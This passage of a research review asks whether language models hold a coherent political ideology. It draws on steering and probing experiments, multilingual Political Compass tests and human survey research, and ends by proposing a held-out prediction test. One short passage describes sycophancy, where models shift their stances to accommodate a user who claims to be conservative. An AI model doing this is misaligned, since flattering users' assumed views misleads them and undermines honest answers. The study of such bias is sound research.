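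Tam then tried steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. When steered in the Democratic direction, the model described Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, as fairer and more effective, but when steered in the Republican direction, it called the proposal a nightmare for taxpayers. Steering also affected answers to some questions that were not openly political. The model recommended moving to cities such as Portland and Seattle under Democratic steering and Omaha and Tulsa under Republican steering, though its advice on buying a car did not become noticeably partisan.

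Other prompts did not follow the pattern. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, a Democratic idea in recent years, the model warned of a threat to democracy when pushed left and argued that expansion is constitutional when pushed right.

Steering shows that a direction can change a model's answers, but researchers have to remove the direction to find out whether the model's ordinary answers depend on it. When Tam removed the partisan direction at layer 18, the model described Senator Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care and the repeal of Obamacare a public health crisis. One of these policy answers leans right and the other left, and neither depended on the removed direction. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction or re-emerge in later layers.

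### Before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the same 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of a Llama model. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster for the American people and that access to abortion should be a right. It seems to have continued each sentence in whatever political voice suited the sentence. The post-trained model described the issue neutrally or listed arguments on both sides.

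That is consistent with the evidence that post-training strengthened a left-wing lean on questionnaires, since a model can complete an unfinished sentence without making the kind of choice a questionnaire requires.

Tam also examined five features with recognisable political content. Some were active on a few of the 84 sentences in the base model, but none were active on any of them in the post-trained model. The base model described federal diversity programmes as a joke when Tam artificially activated the feature for attacks on Biden, and as a moral imperative when Tam activated one for progressive advocacy. The post-trained model described them neutrally both times.

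Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output. That is too strong as a general claim, because in *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering along the whole partisan direction did change this post-trained model's answers. At the same strength, the whole direction moved the model's partisan score about eight times as far as either of these two features. Post-training may have weakened the connection enough to block a small push but not a large one. Still, the experiment shows that a model can contain partisan features that have little influence on what it normally writes.

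It also shows how an internal measurement can mislead. The post-trained model's average score on the partisan direction was slightly Republican, even though its text was neutral. About two thirds of that score was a constant that came from the congressional tweets used to train the autoencoder. Much of the rest came from a feature for formal text with numbered points, which was more common in Republican tweets. The base model's scores are even harder to interpret, as Tam acknowledges, because the probe was trained only on the post-trained model's activations.

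### Do directions work across languages?

If a model has a shared political representation, a direction found in English should also work in other languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested this after measuring how much answers to the Political Compass differed across 14 languages. All seven models gave significantly different scores in different languages. English answers were usually among the furthest left and most libertarian, while Turkish and Slovenian answers were often closer to the centre. Larger models' scores generally differed between more pairs of languages. In the Aya Expanse family, social scores differed significantly in 28 of 91 language pairs for the smaller model and 53 for the larger one.

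For the steering experiment, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and 2,560 English texts, half liberal and half conservative. They trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, components that pass information between different parts of a text, and chose the 256 heads that best distinguished the two kinds of text. For each head, they subtracted the average activation on one kind of text from the average on the other and scaled the result to a length of 1. While the model answered, they changed each head's output by

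α × σ × direction

where σ is the usual spread of the head's activations along that direction and α is the strength of the push. In the main test α was 25, so they moved each head by 25 standard deviations. That is far beyond normal variation, so the test shows what the model can be made to answer, not what usually determines its answers.

Steering moved English answers towards the intended side under all 11 wordings of the prompt. The same English directions also moved answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But steering often stopped the model from giving a usable answer. The table shows the average number of unusable answers out of 62.

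| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

Steering toward liberal answers made more than half of the Turkish answers unusable, so the score from the rest is weak evidence about the model's politics. The Slovenian result is the most convincing because nearly all of the answers stayed usable. It fits Weeber and colleagues' finding that political training in English alone moved answers in five languages. A shift of the same size in every language, whether from training or steering, would leave the gaps between languages unchanged, so the steering results don't conflict with the differences in Political Compass scores.

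### One axis or several?

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions on economic, diplomatic, civil and social issues in eight open models. They had GPT-4o write left-wing and right-wing statements about 970 news headlines. On economic issues, for example, the left-wing statements favoured equality and the right-wing ones favoured markets.

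They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, one method gave a similarity of 0.85 between the directions for economic equality, a left-wing position, and civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the similarity had fallen to −0.17, and the directions for the four kinds of issue were largely separate. The high early similarity probably has little to do with ideology, since the two positions are on opposite sides politically. Probes for the separate kinds of issue also classified the lean of unfamiliar statements more accurately than a general left-right probe.

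This counts against the idea that the model places every issue on a single axis. However, the method may exaggerate the separation, because GPT-4o wrote the statements from different definitions for each kind of issue, so a probe could partly be detecting their vocabulary. Even if the directions are separate, fine-tuning could move a model along several of them at once, just as a person who distinguishes economic from social conservatism can become more conservative on both.

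### Representing an outlook and acting from one

A model needs some representation of left and right to summarise a political debate, recognise a partisan tweet or play a conservative senator. Any capable model should therefore contain political directions, even if its ordinary answers follow no consistent outlook, so finding these directions doesn't show that the model has an ideology of its own.

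Hu and colleagues found an example of this difference when they asked Mistral 7B about higher taxes on the rich while steering it to the right. In the later layers the most likely next word was "negative", but in the last two layers it became "subject", which would begin an answer that the question is subjective. They interpret this as a difference between the model's internal intentions and its output. A safer interpretation is that a political judgement was available inside the model and a later step kept it out of the answer. The researchers' steering also partly produced that judgement.

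In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values models express unprompted with those a prompt tells them to express. They studied ten general values, such as tradition and security. For each value, they collected answers to real users' questions with and without an instruction to prioritise it. In each condition, they calculated how activations differed between answers that expressed the value and answers that did not. The two resulting directions overlapped only partly. The part found only with instructions made models follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation, while the part found only without instructions made their answers more varied.

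If political outlooks work in the same way, a direction found by asking a model to play a conservative would partly measure how readily it follows instructions. To explain a model's ordinary stances, researchers would have to look for directions in its ordinary answers. They could then check whether changes along a direction that occur without steering predict changes in stance on several issues, and whether removing the direction stops those stances from changing together.

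Fine-tuning is better evidence about behaviour, because the trained copies of GPT-4.1 gave different answers without anyone changing their activations. But the training may have created the outlook that it appeared to reveal. GPT-4.1 must already have associated views on economics with views on crime, since 200 answers about economics could not have taught it to, but those associations may not have shaped the original model's answers. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns many characters from human text, and after post-training it mostly plays one of them. Training on right-wing economics could make it play a different one, such as a conservative economist, whose opinions on crime it had already learned. Graham and colleagues think an explanation like this is likely, but they leave open whether a single identity inside the model produces all the changes.

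The associations that linked economics to criminal justice after fine-tuning were already in the model, but the right-wing examples in the prompting experiments were not enough to activate them.

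## Does variation across contexts rule out a single ideology?

The experiments on language, wording and apparent askers suggest a short argument against calling any model left-wing or right-wing:

1. A model with a single ideology would take the same stance on an issue in every context.
2. Models take different stances on the same issue in different contexts.
3. So these models do not have a single ideology.

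The second premise is true of at least some models and issues, since GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in Greek and Türkiye in Turkish. The first premise is much weaker. Someone with settled egalitarian views could support a higher minimum wage in the United States but not in France, where the minimum is already far above the American federal one. If a model assumes that a question in French is about France, the same outlook could lead it to answer differently in French and English.

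A more defensible premise is that a single ideology produces the same stance, apart from random variation, when the question and the facts recalled stay the same. Changing the language can alter both, so a reversal between languages does not by itself refute a single ideology. Studies of people show roughly how much answers can change when the respondents' politics are the same.

### Bilingual respondents

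Taeku Lee and Efrén Pérez compared Latinos interviewed in English with Latinos interviewed in Spanish in two large American surveys, from 1989–90 and 2006. According to Pacific Standard's *Where Do Latinos Stand on Major Political Issues?*, the English interviewees were more patriotic and less willing to accept unequal life chances. The Spanish interviewees trusted officials more and wanted the government to do more to solve problems. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for education, national origin, citizenship and immigrant generation.

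Different people answered in each language, so the groups may have differed in ways the surveys did not measure. Lee (2001), in *Language-of-Interview Effects and Latino Mass Opinion*, concluded that differences between the samples, measurement error and the wish to give acceptable answers did not fully explain the gaps between languages. Experiments that assign the language at random are better evidence of its effect.

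Pérez and Tavits (2017), in *Language Shapes People’s Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, randomly assigned 1,200 bilingual adults in Estonia to an interview in Estonian or Russian. Estonian speakers use the present tense for future events, while Russian has a separate future tense. They expected the future to seem closer in Estonian, which should increase support for policies with immediate costs and later benefits. People interviewed in Estonian were more supportive of a green gas tax. Support for criminalising prostitution, which has no obvious connection with the future, did not differ. The shift was issue-specific, and it appeared between groups whose politics should have been the same on average because they were randomly assigned.

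The role of grammar is disputed. *Low-certainty modals not future tenses cause increased psychological discounting in English* argues that the existing evidence does not support the future-tense explanation, and points instead to words that express uncertainty, such as "might". The interview language could still have affected support for the gas tax for another reason. Pérez and Tavits also found that, in an international survey, people whose home language has no obligatory future tense were 8% more likely to support environmental protection, but speakers of different languages differ in many other ways.

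Pérez and Tavits report in *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality* that Estonian–Russian bilinguals gave more liberal answers about gender equality when assigned to answer in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, because speaking Russian may also bring Russian culture to mind.

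*Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality* (Tavits and Pérez, 2019) avoided this problem by changing only a pronoun within Swedish. In the first of three experiments, 315 people described a picture of someone walking a dog, using the Swedish word for "he", "she" or the gender-neutral *hen*. They then made up a name for a person running for office. If half of those who used "he" chose a male name, the published estimate implies that about 36% of those who used *hen* would do so.

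People who chose other names also tended to have more favourable views of gay and transgender people. Multiplying the estimates for the two steps gives the pronoun an estimated effect on these views of only about 0.1 standard deviations. The second step, from names to views, is less certain than the first because the researchers assigned the pronouns but not the names.

Some differences between languages come from the questionnaire. In *Language Barriers*, Velez, Saavedra Cisneros and Gomez (2024) randomly assigned 3,026 bilingual Latinos across four studies to answer in English or Spanish. They found that questions about identity, attitudes and political knowledge worked differently in the two languages, so even in people, a different score in Spanish may not mean a different attitude.

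Language can also change which political division seems most important. In the two experiments of *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (2018), bilinguals interviewed in a minority language ranked ethnic relations as a more important issue and were better at identifying the country's anti-minority party. Margit Tavits explains in *Voicing politics* (2022), an article from Washington University in St. Louis, that people are more likely to think about politics in terms of left and right when they use the majority language.

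A change of this kind can reverse an answer without changing the person's views. Suppose a voter scores +2 for favouring free markets and −2 for opposing restrictions on minorities, and is considering a party that wants both free markets and restrictions. If economics gets 70% of the weight and ethnic relations 30%, the party's total is 1.4 − 0.6 = +0.8, so the voter supports it. If the weights are swapped, the total is −0.8 and the voter opposes it. The earlier formula for a model's answers uses the same weights in every context, so this reversal would appear in it as an issue-specific shift.

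### What comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offer a general explanation for such changes. They propose that most people have reasons, which they call considerations, to favour either side of most issues. In their account, people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and a consideration is more likely to come to mind if they have thought about it recently.

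For example, suppose 80% of a person's considerations on an issue are liberal. If one comes to mind in each interview and decides the answer, the answers in two interviews will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If five come to mind and the majority decides, they will match 89% of the time. Now suppose that a change of language makes each conservative consideration six times as likely to come to mind. Conservative considerations will then make up 60% of those recalled, and the person will usually give a conservative answer, even though the full set of considerations has not changed.

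People's answers also vary this much. When an American survey repeated two questions after six months, only 45% to 55% of respondents gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first considered whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

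Zaller and Feldman tested their theory with a 1987 survey that interviewed people twice, a month apart, and asked what came to mind about three policies. One teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education, but a month later wanted cuts because the government was too big. Of the people who explained their answers afterwards, those with equal numbers of liberal and conservative remarks repeated their answer 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the policy, compared with 87% to 96% for those whose remarks were all on one side. The evenly divided groups had only 7 to 11 people each, but the difference is large and appeared for all three policies.

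*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) challenges part of this explanation. In 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again a few minutes later. If recent thoughts caused these changes, showing people the same preceding question both times should have made their answers more stable, but it had little effect. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decisions. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice. When asked to vote for four offices, 45% still split their votes between the two candidates.

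This challenges the theory's explanation of random changes, but not its explanation of context effects, since the preceding questions did shift people's answers. A preceding question that shifts both answers equally changes the stance without making it less stable. For the same reason, a model may give the same answer in every run of one prompt and still give the opposite answer in another language.

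Comparing models with people doesn't clearly favour either side of the argument about ideology. Zaller and Feldman conclude that most survey answers do not express a "true attitude", though they accept that people have stable tendencies behind their changing answers. Requiring identical answers in every context would mean denying that most people have an ideology, and anyone who accepts stable tendencies in people should also look for them in models.

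### Do models vary in the same way as people?

Some results for models fit Zaller and Feldman's theory. When Salnikov and colleagues put both national viewpoints in the prompt, language hardly mattered, as one would expect if language works mainly by changing which arguments the model uses. In a test on factual questions, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case and then sampled several probability estimates after each. About half of the variation in the estimates depended on which line of reasoning came before them.

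Other results do not fit. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to affect people's answers, such as listing the options in a different order or replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden". Others differed only by typos or scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore. No model reproduced all the human effects, and all nine reacted to the typos or scrambled letters. People are usually easiest to influence when they are uncertain, but the models were no more likely to change their answers when they were uncertain.

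These were older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so current ones may behave differently. But a typo that changes a model's stance doesn't give it a new political consideration. Human inconsistency therefore shows that stances can vary while the underlying outlook stays stable, but not that a particular model's stances vary for the same reason people's do.

### Stable if-then patterns

Personality psychologists faced a similar problem because people who are friendly or aggressive in one situation often aren't in another. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that this variation can be part of someone's personality. One child may become aggressive when an adult gives a warning, and another when other children tease. An average over all situations would hide this difference.

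Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. The observers recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression in five situations, including teasing by another child and praise from an adult. The researchers compared each child with the average child in the same situation, then compared the child's pattern across two separate sets of occasions. If the remaining variation were only noise, the two patterns would have an average correlation of zero. For two children whose results they show in detail, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.49.

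Researchers could do the same with models by measuring how a model's answers change across languages with one set of wordings, then checking whether the pattern is the same with another set. GPT-3.5's shift in French on the Political Compass would partly pass this test, because it persisted after rewording in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' experiments, but its shift in Spanish would fail. As with the children, researchers should first subtract the average change across models, so that the pattern describes the particular model and not an effect that French has on all of them.

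A stable pattern shows that something lasting in the model affects its answers, but that need not be an ideology. A model that always favoured Greece when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish would be stable, but nobody could use that pattern to predict its stance on taxes.

### How much variation can an ideology allow?

Pointing to context to defend the claim that a model has a single ideology can make the claim impossible to test. If the model can take any stance in any context and still have the same ideology, no answer could count against the claim, and knowing the ideology would not help predict the model's answers.

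Assuming only one hidden variable does not solve this problem. One could write a model's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions as a string of 30 ones and zeros and read it as a single number. That number would reproduce every answer, but it would not help predict the answer to a 31st question. Smolin and Wilder make the same point about beliefs, so they allow only simple relationships between the hidden variable and the answers, in which a stronger belief that something is true always makes the corresponding choice more likely.

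Their results show that a model's choices can depend on a single variable even when its answers are inconsistent. They presented equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief before choosing to bet, so they could make different choices in equivalent situations. Even so, their choices in each version depended on the same estimated belief. For the most capable models, a rule fitted to two versions also predicted choices in the third and ranked nearly all pairs of choices correctly.

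The political equivalent would be a hidden position that makes right-wing answers more likely on every left–right issue, with a limited adjustment for each context. Researchers would have to estimate that adjustment from some issues and use it to predict answers on others. If every issue needs its own adjustment in every language, the hidden position provides no information beyond a list of the answers.

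### One disposition, many stances

A single non-political cause can also produce many different stances. Sycophancy, for example, can shift answers on many issues at once, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with self-described conservatives. A sycophantic model might also treat a prompt in Greek as a sign that the user is Greek, and therefore favour Greece in its answers.

A model that imitated the texts in each language would give the same answer about the Aegean. Its stances would form an organised outlook only to the extent that those texts did.

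Researchers could separate the two causes by asking a model about the islands in Turkish while claiming to be Greek. A model that accommodates the user should favour Greece, while one that imitates Turkish texts should favour Türkiye. Many models probably do some of both, so the test should measure how much each cue changes the answer.

A preference for the status quo can make a model look left-wing in one language and right-wing in another. Suppose a model opposes large changes and answers as if the language of a question indicates which country it is about. In English, it might oppose introducing universal public health insurance in the United States, which is a right-wing stance there. In French, it might oppose abolishing public health insurance in France, which looks left-wing. Its left–right score would reverse between the two languages even though its disposition is the same.

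Grok and Mistral tended to vote No in Swiss referendums, which would fit such a preference. But Mistral voted Yes more than twice as often in Italian as in German, so language can also change the strength of the preference. Opposing change could be a political outlook, since caution about reform is one of the traditional meanings of conservatism. To show that a model has this outlook, researchers would need to reverse the proposals and check that it votes against both introducing and abolishing the same policy. A model that is simply biased toward the word "No" should still answer No when asked whether to keep an existing policy.

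### Why uniform answers are not enough

Consistent answers across contexts don't prove that a model has an ideology. A developer could train a model in every language to give specific answers on abortion, gun control and immigration. The model would then be perfectly consistent on those issues. But if the training didn't affect its answers on other issues, its answer on abortion wouldn't help predict its answer on a new one, such as fishing quotas.

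A rule to present both sides of every dispute would also make a model's answers look the same in every language, and memorization could have the same effect. For example, if GPT-5.4 had memorized the results of the Swiss referendums, it could have voted as consistently as it did in all four languages without having a political outlook.

Fine-tuning on one issue, as with GPT-4.1 and economics, is a better test of whether the issues are connected, though it doesn't show why the model's answers were consistent before fine-tuning.

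### A test on hidden answers

Suppose researchers asked one model about 30 issues in six languages, with four wordings of each question and ten runs of each prompt, for a total of 7,200 answers. The issues should include domestic questions, such as taxes and policing, and disputes between countries whose languages are in the test. Agreement should favour one side in two of the wordings and the other side in the other two, so that any general tendency to agree cancels out.

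Researchers would need to ask each question in a separate conversation, because earlier political questions could make a model's later answers more ideologically consistent. Zaller and Feldman cite research that found this effect in people with a clear political leaning, who gave more consistent answers after placing themselves on a liberal–conservative scale.

Averaging the ten runs leaves 720 scores, one for each combination of issue, language and wording. The researchers could divide the issues into three groups of ten and the languages into three pairs. They would then hide the scores for one group of issues in one pair of languages and predict these 80 scores from the other 640. After nine rounds, they would have predicted every score once. They would have to hide all four wordings in a language together, because otherwise the score for a nearly identical prompt could reveal the hidden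 one.

The three accounts of model ideology lead to different predictions. If the model has a fixed ideology, its hidden score on an issue should match its average on that issue in the other languages. If its ideology moves as a whole, researchers should be able to improve this prediction by estimating the shift in the hidden languages from the other 20 issues, multiplying it by each hidden issue's weight, and adding it to the average.

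If different cues trigger separate responses, researchers need a rule for how those cues affect answers before they look at the hidden scores. For example, the rule might be that answers about an international dispute shift towards the side whose language the prompt uses. Researchers could estimate the size of this shift from the other disputes.

The table shows the average squared error of each prediction in an invented example. Noise contributes 0.02 and real differences between contexts, if there are any, contribute 0.10. The example leaves out errors in estimating the shifts and weights.

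| How the model behaves | Predicting no change | Predicting a common shift | Predicting from the cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ideology | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ideology moves as a whole | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Separate responses, correct rule | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Separate responses, wrong rule | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A fixed ideology is the best explanation if predicting no change is as accurate as the noise allows. If the common shift makes predictions much more accurate, that favours an ideology that moves as a whole. If the common shift doesn't help and errors remain well above the noise, the model's responses are probably separate, even if nobody has found the right rule for predicting them.

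Real results would probably be mixed. The share of the variation between contexts that a common shift predicts is

share = (error predicting no change − error predicting a common shift) / (error predicting no change − noise)

If the common shift reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.07, the share would be 0.05/0.10, or 50%. A single overall score would then be useful in each language but would miss half of what changes.

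The test would detect a shift across all 30 issues more easily than a shift on one. If a model chose each of two answers half the time, which is the worst case for noise, a change between two languages would have to be about 22 percentage points to be detectable on one issue, but only about 4 points if it affected all 30 issues equally.

Six languages are also a small sample for estimating how strongly each issue depends on a common axis. When two are held out, the other four provide only three independent differences between languages. Researchers could instead estimate the strength of each issue's dependence from voters or from many other models, but those estimates might be wrong for this model.

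Even clear evidence of a common shift would not show that its cause was political, because a model's answers on many issues could also move together if it accommodated the user or gave milder answers in some languages. The result would also apply only to the languages and wordings tested. A model that gave the same answers in all six languages might still change them for a user who claimed to be a conservative Republican.

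If predicting no change worked best, the researchers would still have to test whether the issues were connected, because each hidden issue appears in other languages during fitting. They could hide ten issues in every language and predict them from the model's positions on the other 20, using baselines and weights from voters. This would detect unrelated answers, but it would not detect whether a developer had separately trained the model to give the usual left-wing answer on each of the 30 issues, since those answers would follow the voters' pattern. To detect that, researchers would have to fine-tune the model to change its answer on one issue and check whether its answers on the other 29 changed too.
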